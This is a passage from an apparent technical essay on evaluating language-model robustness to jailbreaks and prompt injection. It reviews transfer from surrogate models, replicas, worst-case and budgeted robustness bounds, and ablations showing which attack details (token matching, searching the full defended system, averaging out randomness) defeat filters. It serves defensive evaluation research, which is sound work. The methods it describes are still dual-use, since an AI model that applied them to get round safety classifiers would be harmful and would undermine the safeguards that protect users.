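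Whether a secret undermines the argument depends on how long the secret stays the same. Suppose the searcher buys a second twenty-switch lock of the same model, with a different combination, and practises on it. This reveals how the display works but nothing about the original's combination. With access to the original, the searcher could open it in at most 21 queries. But if the original draws a new combination before every attempt, readings from one attempt don't help with the next, and the searcher has about a one-in-a-million chance per try with either live access or practice.

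*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a defence that wraps each piece of text the model reads in a marker containing a random string, and labels it with how far the model should trust it. A malicious web page can't forge a trusted label without knowing the string. An exact copy would show an attacker how the markers work, but the live system draws a new string for each request. Live queries wouldn't reveal the next string either, so an attacker with live access has no advantage over one with a copy against this defence. Both have to find an attack that works without forging the label.

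An unpublished system prompt or a user's private data lasts longer. Shi and colleagues consider an attacker who emails a Gemini user an injection $x$, hoping that the agent will send back some private data $d$. The attacker knows neither $d$ nor exactly what the user will ask, $u$. The best injection is therefore the one that works most often across the possibilities:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{d,u}\big[A(x,d,u)\big],$$

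where $A$ is 1 if the agent sends the data in the right format and 0 otherwise. Since the real distribution of $d$ and $u$ is unknown, the attacker optimises over made-up conversations and private data, and the researchers measure success on examples that the search did not use. If real users write differently from the made-up ones, a faithful copy of the model will still give the wrong answer about which injection is best. Repeated attempts on one real user could reveal something about that user which no copy contains.

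The premise about accounts can fail even when the copy is perfect. Anthropic uses access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers, so whether a prompt works can depend on who sends it. If a provider closes an account after one blocked attempt, a prompt with $q = 0.5$ has a 50% chance of working, and the attacker needs another account to try again. The same rule is far worse for someone searching on the live system, because the search may fail many thousands of times and they could lose an account on the first failure. Account-level enforcement therefore makes the copy more valuable for the search, even though it makes the replay less reliable.

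### How much prompts lose in transfer

Most attackers don't have an exact copy of a closed system. The easiest alternative is to search for a jailbreak on an open model and hope that it transfers to the closed one.

The best-known evidence is from 2023 and concerns models that are long out of date. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* used GCG to find strings that, when added to a harmful request, made small open models comply. The researchers searched on Vicuna models, and in one run on Guanaco models as well. They then tried the strings on closed models with 388 new requests. The percentages below are attack success rates, and the Vicuna row gives the result for the better of two strings.

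| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| String from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| String from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of the strings, including a combined one | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for GPT-4, 53.6%. The test for success on PaLM 2 was lenient, since the researchers drew eight answers and counted a success if the model complied in any of them.

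The results across targets suggest that similarity between the source model and the target matters. Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from ChatGPT, so it was partly a replica of GPT-3.5, the target on which the strings worked best. It was a poor stand-in for Claude 2. The researchers suggested testing this by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. In one experiment, strings from Llama models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better than strings from other sources, although that result was an average over several targets.

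Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that transfer depends on how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model and how similarly the source and target represent text internally. An attacker therefore does better with a surrogate whose internal representations are similar to the target's, but usually can't measure that similarity when the target is a closed model.

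A long search on a surrogate can make transfer worse. In the 2023 experiments, GCG's score on the open models improved quickly, then levelled off. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, which suggests the strings had overfitted to the open models. An attacker who watches only the surrogate can't see when this happens. *JailBound* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompts transferred from an open Qwen model, made by Alibaba, to other models. On Claude Opus 4.5, the prompts that scored highest on Qwen worked 13.7% of the time, while prompts chosen from states where Qwen's safety behaviour was more sensitive worked 21.3% of the time.

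Transfer to newer models varies widely. *JailBound*'s average transfer rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that GCG injections from open models succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the Qwen family, strings from a small model still succeeded 24–36% of the time on much larger ones.

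Part of the gap may come from comparing jailbreaks with injections, and the search method probably matters too. GCG optimises exact tokens, but the injection researchers concluded that an injected text's meaning mattered more than its exact tokens. I would not quote any one of these figures as the transfer rate from open to closed models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which attacks transferred better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that broke the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models. This is partly a selection effect, because an attack that beats a robust model is likely to be strong.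 But it still makes surrogates less useful to attackers, since the models they can download tend to be easier to break than their targets.

Attacks optimised on a closely related model can be much less effective on the target. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies attacks that plant instructions in the memory of an AI agent. The researchers optimised prompts on GPT-5-mini and replayed them on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one memory system, from 60% to 35% with another, and from 85% to 0% with a third. They attribute the largest drops to memory systems that need the injected text in a precise format. Poor transfer may not explain the whole drop, however, because GPT-5 might have resisted more attacks than GPT-5-mini even if the researchers had optimised the prompts directly against it.

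### Searching on the target itself

A cleaner comparison keeps the target the same and varies whether the attacker can query it. Hayase and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, trying to make it produce an exact harmful sentence, which is harder than getting it to comply in its own words. Strings that GCG found on the 13-billion-parameter version never worked. The researchers' own method used the larger model to pick promising candidates, then queried the target to decide which to keep, and succeeded 38.8% of the time. Success rose to 79.1% when the method also used the target to pick the candidates.

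This method requires much less of the surrogate than pure transfer does. The surrogate only has to rank candidates somewhat better than chance, because queries to the target correct its errors. To attack a version of GPT-3.5, the researchers used an open model without safety training as the surrogate. It would have been useless for pure transfer, since it had no refusals to overcome, but it still worked as a filter. With a limit of 20 cents per sentence, the attack produced 86.0% of 574 harmful sentences. The starting prompt alone produced about 28%, before any search. The whole experiment cost about $80.

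These results depended on token probabilities, and the experiments on open models used nearly 400 times as many queries as the GPT-3.5 attack. The results show that direct feedback as detailed as token probabilities can make up for a bad surrogate.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a system from open models, with one classifier filtering the language model's inputs and another filtering its outputs, and compared attacks with different levels of access to it. Three standard attacks failed on a set of clearly harmful requests. An attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could query the target and see which component had blocked each prompt. A version that searched for prompts on a stand-in system, without querying the target, succeeded 33% of the time.

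The gap between 71% and 33% reflects both the imperfect copy and a difference in the information available to the attacker. In the transfer version, the attacker had white-box access to every component of the stand-in, so the search had better information than the one with live queries. Despite that advantage, the transfer attack succeeded less than half as often. But 33% is far above the zero that the standard attacks achieved, so a defender can't rely on keeping attackers away from the live system.

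*Climbing the Hill* shows the value of access for an attacker model that can be transferred between targets and write new prompts for each one. Training on GPT-5.6-Terra raised the attacker model's success rate against Terra within ten attempts from 6.1% to 45.0%. Without further training, its success rate against GPT-5.6-Sol was 7.3%. Sol is more robust than Terra, so the fall from 45.0% to 7.3% overstates what was lost in transfer. The rise on Terra is better evidence of the value of access because the target stayed the same.

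### Does a replica help?

An attacker can try to turn a surrogate into a replica of the target by training it on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues found that this made jailbreaks transfer better from the surrogate to the target, even when the training used only answers to harmless prompts. An attacker could therefore send the target only ordinary questions, which would be much less suspicious than thousands of failed jailbreaks, and search for jailbreaks privately on the surrogate.

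But harmless answers may not teach a replica when to refuse. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B and trained an open Llama model on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. The replica answered harmless medical questions much like Meditron, but it gave unsafe answers to 86% of the harmful medical prompts it was tested on, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before training.

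A replica like this is a poor test of whether a jailbreak will work on the target, because many prompts that work on the replica would fail on the target. It could still help rank candidate prompts, as the open model without safety training did. That would reconcile the two findings, but Jahan and Sun did not test whether attacks found on their replica worked on Meditron.

An attacker who has read a description of a defence can rebuild it instead of imitating the target's answers. Shkolnikov tested his own defence, which has a model rewrite untrusted text as plain statements, without any commands, before using it, against two attackers. One was an informed insider who built a replica of the rewriting step, and the other saw only the target's outputs. In both cases a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and the target used a Gemma model with 26 billion. The defence held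 in 87% of the 30 scenarios against each attacker, compared with 94% on a separate set of static attacks.

Thirty scenarios are too few to show that the replica didn't help. The 95% interval for each result runs from 70% to 95%. If the two sets of trials are treated as independent, the difference between the results has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so the replica could have given a substantial advantage or none.

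Shkolnikov also gave the black-box attacker the grader that scored the experiment, which reported whether each injection had survived. A real attacker would lack this help and might struggle to tell if an attempt worked, because his defence answers normally whether or not it has removed an injection. Access to the grader probably narrowed the gap between the two attackers. Shkolnikov points out that an attacker without it could do no better than the measured rate.

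More importantly, both attackers were allowed only ten attempts. An attacker uses a replica mainly to escape query limits, but could easily make ten attempts on the deployed model too. To measure what the replica adds, the experiment would have to allow thousands of attempts on it while holding the black-box attacker to a real provider's query limits.

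## In what sense is the result an upper bound?

Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who tests a defence to run adaptive attacks "to give an upper bound of robustness". This means that the defended system is at most as robust as the test suggests, and may be less so. Other attacks may do better than the one in the test, even when the testers had an exact copy of the target, so the result is not an upper bound on what attackers can achieve.

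### Measured and worst-case robustness

Take $n$ harmful requests, and let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. An attack here means the whole procedure, including any search. Let $s(a,i)$ be 1 if attack $a$ obtains the forbidden content for request $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The worst-case risk is the share of requests that at least one allowed attack can unlock:

$$R^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a\in A}\, s(a,i).$$

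Worst-case robustness is $1-R^{*}$. Nobody can run every attack in $A$, so testers pick a smaller set $T$ and measure

$$R_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a\in T}\, s(a,i).$$

Measured robustness is $1-R_T$. Every attack in $T$ is also in $A$, so any request that counts towards $R_T$ counts towards $R^{*}$ as well. Therefore

$$R_T \le R^{*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-R_T \;\ge\; 1-R^{*}.$$

Adding attacks to the test can lower the measured robustness, but can never push it below the worst-case robustness.

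The inequality arises because one working prompt proves that an attacker can unlock a request, while even a thousand failed prompts don't rule out that the next one would work. Kang and Kim (2026) put this in terms of logic in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, where they argue that no finite list of passed tests can establish that no exploit exists. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that fails on one input in a billion. Someone who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly appear never to fail, but an attacker who deliberately searches for the failure might still find it.

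This assumes the successes are real. If the judge labels a harmless answer as forbidden, or the testers use methods the threat model doesn't allow, $R_T$ can exceed $R^{*}$. If the target samples its answers at random, the threat model also has to specify how many tries count as one attack.

The requests are usually a sample too. If an attack breaks 85 of 100 randomly chosen requests, its success rate on all requests of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%. Testing more requests narrows that range but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about attacks that nobody tried.

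### Surrogate risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap between measured and worst-case robustness a name. They worked on image classifiers, where an attacker may change an image $x$ only slightly. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a classifier $m_\theta$, $y$ the correct label, and $N_\epsilon(x)$ the set of images within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The true adversarial risk is then

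$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell\big(m_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

which is the share of images that some allowed change would make the classifier mislabel. Finding the worst change for every image is usually infeasible, so a tester relies on a particular attack $f$ to look for it. This gives the surrogate risk

$$\hat L(\theta,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y\big)\Big].$$

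"Surrogate" here means a substitute for the true risk, not a substitute model. Uesato and colleagues call the difference $L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$ the model's obscurity to the attack $f$. A model is highly obscure to an attack if it has many weaknesses that the attack fails to find.

In an ordinary machine-learning test, the error rate on fresh images may be too high or too low by chance, but it is right on average. The surrogate risk is biased downwards however many images the tester uses. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026), makes a similar point about language models that return a verdict, such as those that grade other models' answers. With more test cases, the attack success rate converges on the system's vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks, but one minus that rate is still only an upper bound on robustness, under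 the thesis's assumptions.

Obscurity can't usually be computed, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that used a neural network to clean each image before it was classified. The defence had won a competition in which it faced over 100 attacks whose designers didn't know about it. Its developers had also tested it with images optimised against the undefended classifier, and in a replication of that test it was 75% accurate. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the cleaning network and the classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%, so the defence's obscurity to the earlier attack was 75 percentage points.

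Anyone reading a robustness result can ask whether the test would have found the model's weaknesses if it had any. There was little reason to expect this from the test of the image-cleaning defence, because the attackers had optimised their images against a system without the cleaning step. The test showed mainly that cleaning made these images ineffective.

### Attackers with less access

An attacker who has an exact copy can do anything that an attacker with only live access can do, provided the copy is faithful and the live system treats both attackers alike. Let $A_{\text{live}}$ be the attacks open to someone with live access only, and $A_{\text{copy}}$ those open to someone who also has a copy. Then $A_{\text{live}}$ is contained in $A_{\text{copy}}$, so

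$$R^{*}_{\text{live}} \le R^{*}_{\text{copy}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-R^{*}_{\text{live}} \;\ge\; 1-R^{*}_{\text{copy}}.$$

Worst-case robustness against someone with a copy of the model is a lower bound on robustness against someone without one. This inequality runs in the opposite direction from the one about measured robustness. If 3% of requests withstand every attack that a copy makes possible, then at least 3% withstand every attack possible without one. Carlini and colleagues use the same logic when they note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

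The inequality compares the best possible attacks, but among the attacks that people actually run, one with less access can do better. PixelDefend, another of the image defences that Uesato and colleagues tested, adjusts each image to look more like its training data before classifying it. An attacker with white-box access can try to follow gradients through the whole process, but they shrink to almost nothing on the way. The strongest attack in the developers' evaluation was optimised against the undefended network, and in the replication it left the defence 75% accurate. When Uesato and colleagues switched to a search that used only the system's output scores, which is less information than a white-box attacker has, accuracy fell to about 10%.

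Nasr and colleagues report a milder case for language models. They attacked RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt, with gradients and with reinforcement learning. The gradient attack, which needs the model's internals, succeeded 96% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning attack, which doesn't, succeeded 98% of the time. The difference may be noise, but access to the internals clearly didn't raise the success rate. Athalye and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign, because the white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack too. A white-box attack that does worse should therefore be improved.

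Together, the two inequalities give

$$\underbrace{1-R_{T}}_{\text{measured on the copy}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{1-R^{*}_{\text{copy}}}_{\text{worst case with a copy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{1-R^{*}_{\text{live}}}_{\text{worst case without a copy}}.$$

The robustness measured on a copy and the true robustness against live attackers are both at least as high as the worst-case robustness. These inequalities don't determine which of the two is higher.

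### An example with 100 requests

Suppose a developer tests a target model on 100 harmful requests. A static set of published jailbreaks succeeds on 2 of them. One team searches for attacks on the live system and succeeds on 40, and another searches on an exact copy and succeeds on 85. Nobody knows that the best attacks a copy makes possible would succeed on 97.

| Attack | Requests broken | Robustness | Obscurity |
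|---|---|---|---|
| Static set | 2 | 98% | 95 points |
| Search on the live system | 40 | 60% | 57 points |
| Search on the copy | 85 | 15% | 12 points |
| Best possible attacks with a copy (unknown) | 97 | 3% | none |

The three tests gave valid upper bounds of 98%, 60% and 15% on robustness against attackers with a copy of the model. The search on the copy gave the most informative bound, 15%, because it found the most successes.

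Real attackers might break more than 85 requests even without a copy, because the result is an upper bound on robustness, not on what an attacker can do. The best possible live attack might break 90, using an idea that neither team thought of. That would be consistent with both inequalities, because 90 is below 97. The inequalities guarantee only that live attackers can't break more than 97 requests, and the developer doesn't know that number.

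To claim that live attackers can't break more than 85, the developer would need evidence that the search on the copy came close to the best possible attack. A mathematical proof covering every allowed attack would also give a guaranteed limit, even if nobody had run any attacks.

The bound is also much less informative when an attack fails. If the search on the copy had broken only 2 requests, the developer would know that the target was at most 98% robust, which is true of nearly any system. Such a result may still be good evidence of safety, but only if there is some reason besides the bound to think that a strong search would have found more if more existed.

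### Combining attacks for each request

The static set in the example broke two requests. If the search on the copy missed both, the static set and the search together broke 87, and measured robustness is 13% rather than 15%. $R_T$ already reflects this, because a request counts as broken if any attack in the test unlocked it.

The difference can be large. Suppose two attacks each break 60 of the 100 requests, and 40 of those requests are the same. Together they break 60 + 60 − 40 = 80. With a different overlap, the total could be as low as 60 or as high as 100. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most successful attack for each test case before averaging, rather than choosing the attack with the best average. In the notation used here,

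$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{a\in T}\big(1-s(a,i)\big) \;\le\; \min_{a\in T}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(1-s(a,i)\big).$$

The left side is the robustness when the attacker can use either attack on each request, here 20%. The right side is the robustness against the better single attack, here 40%. An attacker who wants an answer to a particular request can try one attack and then the other, so the left side describes the risk better. Running the second attack only on the requests the first one missed also saves money, because it takes 140 runs instead of 200.

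For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues found that the best single attack often came very close to the combined result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps on small open language models. They tried several versions of two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench. For PAIR, they varied the attacker model's instructions and the number of rounds. The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a made-up code within the prompt and then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 versions of it on each model.

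| Attack | Target | Best single version | All versions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% |

With a single round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. Maple and colleagues conclude that different sets jailbreak different requests. They may be right, but the combined figure is also close to what we would expect if the successes were statistically independent, which is $1 - 0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76 \approx 49\%$. Success on any one try could therefore be mostly chance, in which case running the same instructions three times would have done about as well.

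The explanation doesn't matter for the upper bound. If the threat model allows three tries, a request that an attacker can unlock in three tries counts as unlocked.

Judging errors matter much more because they accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, independently each time. After 36 failed attempts on a request, the chance that at least one counts as a success is $1-0.99^{36} \approx 30\%$. The average version of bijection learning succeeded on only 2.7% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, so a small error rate could account for much of the combined 43%. Anyone combining many attacks should check by hand the requests that only one attack appeared to break.

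### Does some prompt always work?

If every safeguard has a prompt that defeats it, worst-case robustness might be zero for every target, in which case measuring an upper bound on it would be pointless. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. NIST said the proof implies that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no suitable finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

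The main theorem is about an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy divides the prompts into those it blocks and those it lets through. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, since padding a harmful prompt with irrelevant text gives a longer harmful prompt. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. He then shows that for any such checker, there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that it can never verify.

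The statement has the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is more than $n$ bits long". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.

A program could go through every blocked prompt and every possible proof until it finds a proof of the statement for some prompt $x$, then output $x$ and stop. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. If it ever output $x$, then a program far shorter than a million bits would have output $x$, and the statement it had just verified would be false. So the program never finds a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

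The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. Vassilev takes $x$ from the prompts that the policy already blocks. Right after the theorem, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but gives no argument connecting the two, and a real filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it.

The conclusion is also too strong, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt can't be evaded. Such a guardrail is useless, so a sound impossibility result would have to require that harmless inputs get through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes this requirement in a related proof about programs that an AI agent tries to run. It shows that for any non-trivial class of dangerous behaviour, no algorithm can block every program that exhibits it without blocking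 any others. The proof doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. It is also about programs rather than prompts, and it doesn't show how often a guardrail must make mistakes.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. The proof considers two cases. In one, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, even though the statement is false and therefore not a truth that the checker failed to verify.

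A useful language model probably still has a working jailbreak. A finite set of prompts could in principle be checked completely, but Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to do it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. It would be surprising if none worked against a model that still had the forbidden knowledge. But we can infer little about how hard a working prompt is to find from the fact that one exists.

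### Why the bound needs a budget

Cryptography has long made this distinction. For any message encrypted with a 128-bit key, a key that decrypts it exists, and an attacker could find it by trying the $2^{128}$ possibilities one by one. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about five billion billion years on average. The encryption still counts as secure because formal definitions of security cover only attackers with limited computing power.

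A useful definition of worst-case robustness for language models has to do the same. Let $c(a)$ be the cost of attack $a$, and $B$ the attacker's budget. The worst-case risk within that budget is

$$R^{*}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a\in A:\,c(a)\le B}\, s(a,i).$$

A larger budget allows more attacks, so $R^{*}(B)$ never falls as $B$ grows. It may reach 100% with an unlimited budget, yet be low for any budget a real attacker could have. Two systems that would both fail eventually can therefore give very different levels of protection.

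Vassilev's practical advice rests on the same idea. He notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, and he wants defenders to make finding one take more resources than attackers have. He therefore recommends that developers keep searching for new jailbreaks and update their guardrails against each one. After each update, testers have to measure the upper bound again, because it applies only to the version they attacked.

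Naming a budget is compatible with many researchers' refusal to limit an attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for problems as hard as those in cryptography, which already implies a budget, though a very large one.

For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how large a change the attack needed, rather than its success rate, when the attacker can change the image without limit. The success rate should always be 100% in that case, because the attacker can replace a cat with a dog. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be the number of queries or the amount of money needed to get the model to comply with each request. A developer could then report, for example, that attacks succeeded on half the requests within 1,000 queries to the copy and on 85% within 100,000.

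The budget should include every resource that the threat model limits, such as queries to the copy, computing time and submissions to the live system. When testers pool several attacks, it should include the total used by all of them. In the example with 100 requests, the complete claim would be "at most 15% robust against an attacker who can send 100,000 queries per request to an exact copy, then make three live submissions". Other researchers can check that claim, and a developer can compare the stated budget with the resources of the attackers it expects.

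## How close is the bound to the true worst case?

Researchers can find out what makes a bound loose by fixing one fault in a test at a time and seeing how far the measured robustness falls. The usual faults, each of which makes a target look more robust than it is, are a weak search, a small budget, a difference between the system attacked and the system deployed, and randomness that hides the search's progress.

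A judge that misses real successes also loosens the bound, while one that accepts harmless answers can invalidate it.

### Fixing an attack one part at a time

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, rebuilt a GCG-style attack to remove such faults. (This is not the Chen group that used one model's internal states to predict another's refusals.) They tested the attack on three open models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and adding a string of 20 tokens to each.

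The tests covered four deterministic defences, which always treat the same prompt the same way. One is a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text because optimised strings tend to look like gibberish. The other three add text to the prompt: examples of refusals, a reminder to behave responsibly, or a protective string found by optimisation.

Llama-3-8B with the perplexity filter refused all 50 requests when the attack searched on the undefended model and then tried its strings on the defended one, but it refused none when the attack searched on the whole defended system. Across the twelve combinations of four defences and three models, searching on the whole system left robustness at 0% in eleven and at 2% in the other.

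Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the attack at a time, using Llama-3-8B with the perplexity filter. They ran each version from three random starting points. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version of the attack | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack, 100 steps | 90%, 88%, 86% | 88.0% |
| Search on the bare model only | 2%, 0%, 22% | 8.0% |
| Tokens in the search not matched to those in the test | 16%, 4%, 8% | 9.3% |
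| No reuse of strings from earlier requests | 46%, 32%, 30% | 36.0% |
| Gradient guidance added | 42%, 82%, 4% | 42.7% |
| Complete attack, up to 500 steps | 98%, 100%, 100% | 99.3% |

The mismatch in tokens is easy to overlook. Even a neighbouring space can change how the same text splits into tokens. An attack may optimise one sequence of tokens, turn it into text, and send that text to a model that splits it differently, so the model receives a prompt that the search never tested. In this experiment, that error alone would have led a developer to report about 91% robustness instead of 12%.

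The search budget mattered less than either mismatch. The 100-step version already tried 51,200 candidates per request, which took about eleven minutes. Allowing up to 500 steps reduced measured robustness from 12% to just under 1%.

These figures depend on a crude judge, which counts an answer as a success if it contains none of ten refusal phrases, so a rambling or harmless answer can pass. The results near 0% therefore show that the models stopped refusing, but not how often they gave usable harmful answers. The comparison between versions of the attack is more reliable, because the same judge scored them all.

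### Do gradients always help?

In this experiment, adding gradients cut the average success rate by about half, even though gradients are the most detailed feedback an attacker can get.

One likely reason is that the gradient version considered only replacements the gradient ranked highly, so it could miss good ones. The version without gradients drew replacements from the whole vocabulary, ran them through the system and kept the best.

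The evidence that gradients lower the success rate is weak, though. The three runs with gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests. Each search started from the string found for the previous request, so a run that got stuck early may have stayed stuck, and the experiment is closer to three observations than to 150. Chen and colleagues give an interval of 37 to 53 percentage points for the drop, but they calculated it by resampling requests, which doesn't capture the differences between runs.

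The experiment shows that gradients are unreliable. A developer who ran only the gradient version, and only once, could have reported robustness of either 18% or 96%.

It also suggests what an attacker most needs from a copy of the target. The complete attack used the probability that the target would begin its answer in a particular way, and exact knowledge of the filter and of how the model splits text into tokens. It didn't need gradients. An attacker with the model's weights but no copy of the filter would have to search on the bare model, and the version of the attack that did this succeeded 8% of the time.

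### Randomness that hides progress

A search works by comparing candidate prompts, and a defence that randomises how it processes prompts makes those comparisons unreliable. Suppose that changing one token raises a prompt's true score from 0.50 to 0.52, but the defence adds normally distributed random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.10, to every measurement. If the attacker measures each version once, the better version scores higher only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 measurements of each version raises that to 92%, but takes 100 times as many queries.

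Chen and colleagues call this problem obfuscated optimisation, by analogy with the obfuscated gradients of the image defences.

A recent image defence shows how large the effect can be. *Ensemble everything everywhere* gives a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, then combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks on image classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) repeated that test and found 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. The paper's adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 11% and 14% respectively.

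Averaging over the randomness accounted for only part of the attack's improvement. On CIFAR-10, a basic attack with many steps left the defence 54% accurate. Optimising images against a version of the defence with a simpler rule for combining predictions, then transferring them to the real defence, reduced accuracy to 33%. Adding averaging cut it to 28%, and more steps, more averaging and a different objective lowered it further.

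Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the developers' test could find weaknesses known to exist. They retrained the classifier's last layer so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the allowed distance. A good enough attack should then succeed every time, but the developers' original attack succeeded on only 60% of images. A developer can run this check without knowing the best attack on the real defence.

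Attacks can have bugs too. An early version of Zhang and colleagues' own attack changed images by up to ten times the permitted amount, so its results weren't valid upper bounds. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its images, and a separate program checks them against the original defence.

### Why 62% to 88% is a loose bound

Chen and colleagues also attacked three randomised defences for language models. One replaces some of the prompt's tokens with random ones, and another masks tokens. In both, a second model then tries to restore the text. The third, SmoothLLM, changes random characters. These three showed between 62% and 88% robustness against the attack that had left the deterministic defences near 0%.

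The researchers don't believe these figures are close to the worst case. The search was too noisy to converge reliably, even after 1,000 steps. Masking also did better than SmoothLLM. They attribute this to masking's greater randomness, which makes it harder to attack with current methods.

Their other argument is less convincing for jailbreaks. They point out that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for example by telling the model to refuse and explain the danger. A safety detector would then label the prompt safe, so a short string can change its verdict. But the detector would be right, and the target wouldn't produce anything forbidden.

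A much simpler attack in the same study provides better evidence. It fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and uses no information about the defences. On Vicuna, robustness to this attack was 16% with random replacement and 30% with masking, compared with 82% and 86% against the optimised strings. The simple attack uses far more than 20 tokens, so it doesn't disprove the higher figures for short strings, but real attackers can also use long prompts.

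The difference was smaller on Llama-3-8B, and Llama-2-7B refused every request. Oddly, Vicuna without any defence was 66% robust to the same attack. The random changes may have made Vicuna more compliant, or the judge may have counted garbled answers as successes.

### A guarantee from below

Randomised smoothing gives a proven limit on how bad the worst case can be, using the same randomness that makes these defences hard to attack. Chen and colleagues applied it to safety detectors, which read a prompt and label it harmful or safe. The version with masking works as follows:

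1. Make many copies of the prompt, and in each one mask every token independently with probability $\beta$.
2. Have a model fill in the gaps, then run the detector on each copy.
3. Block the prompt if the share of copies labelled harmful reaches a threshold $\tau$.

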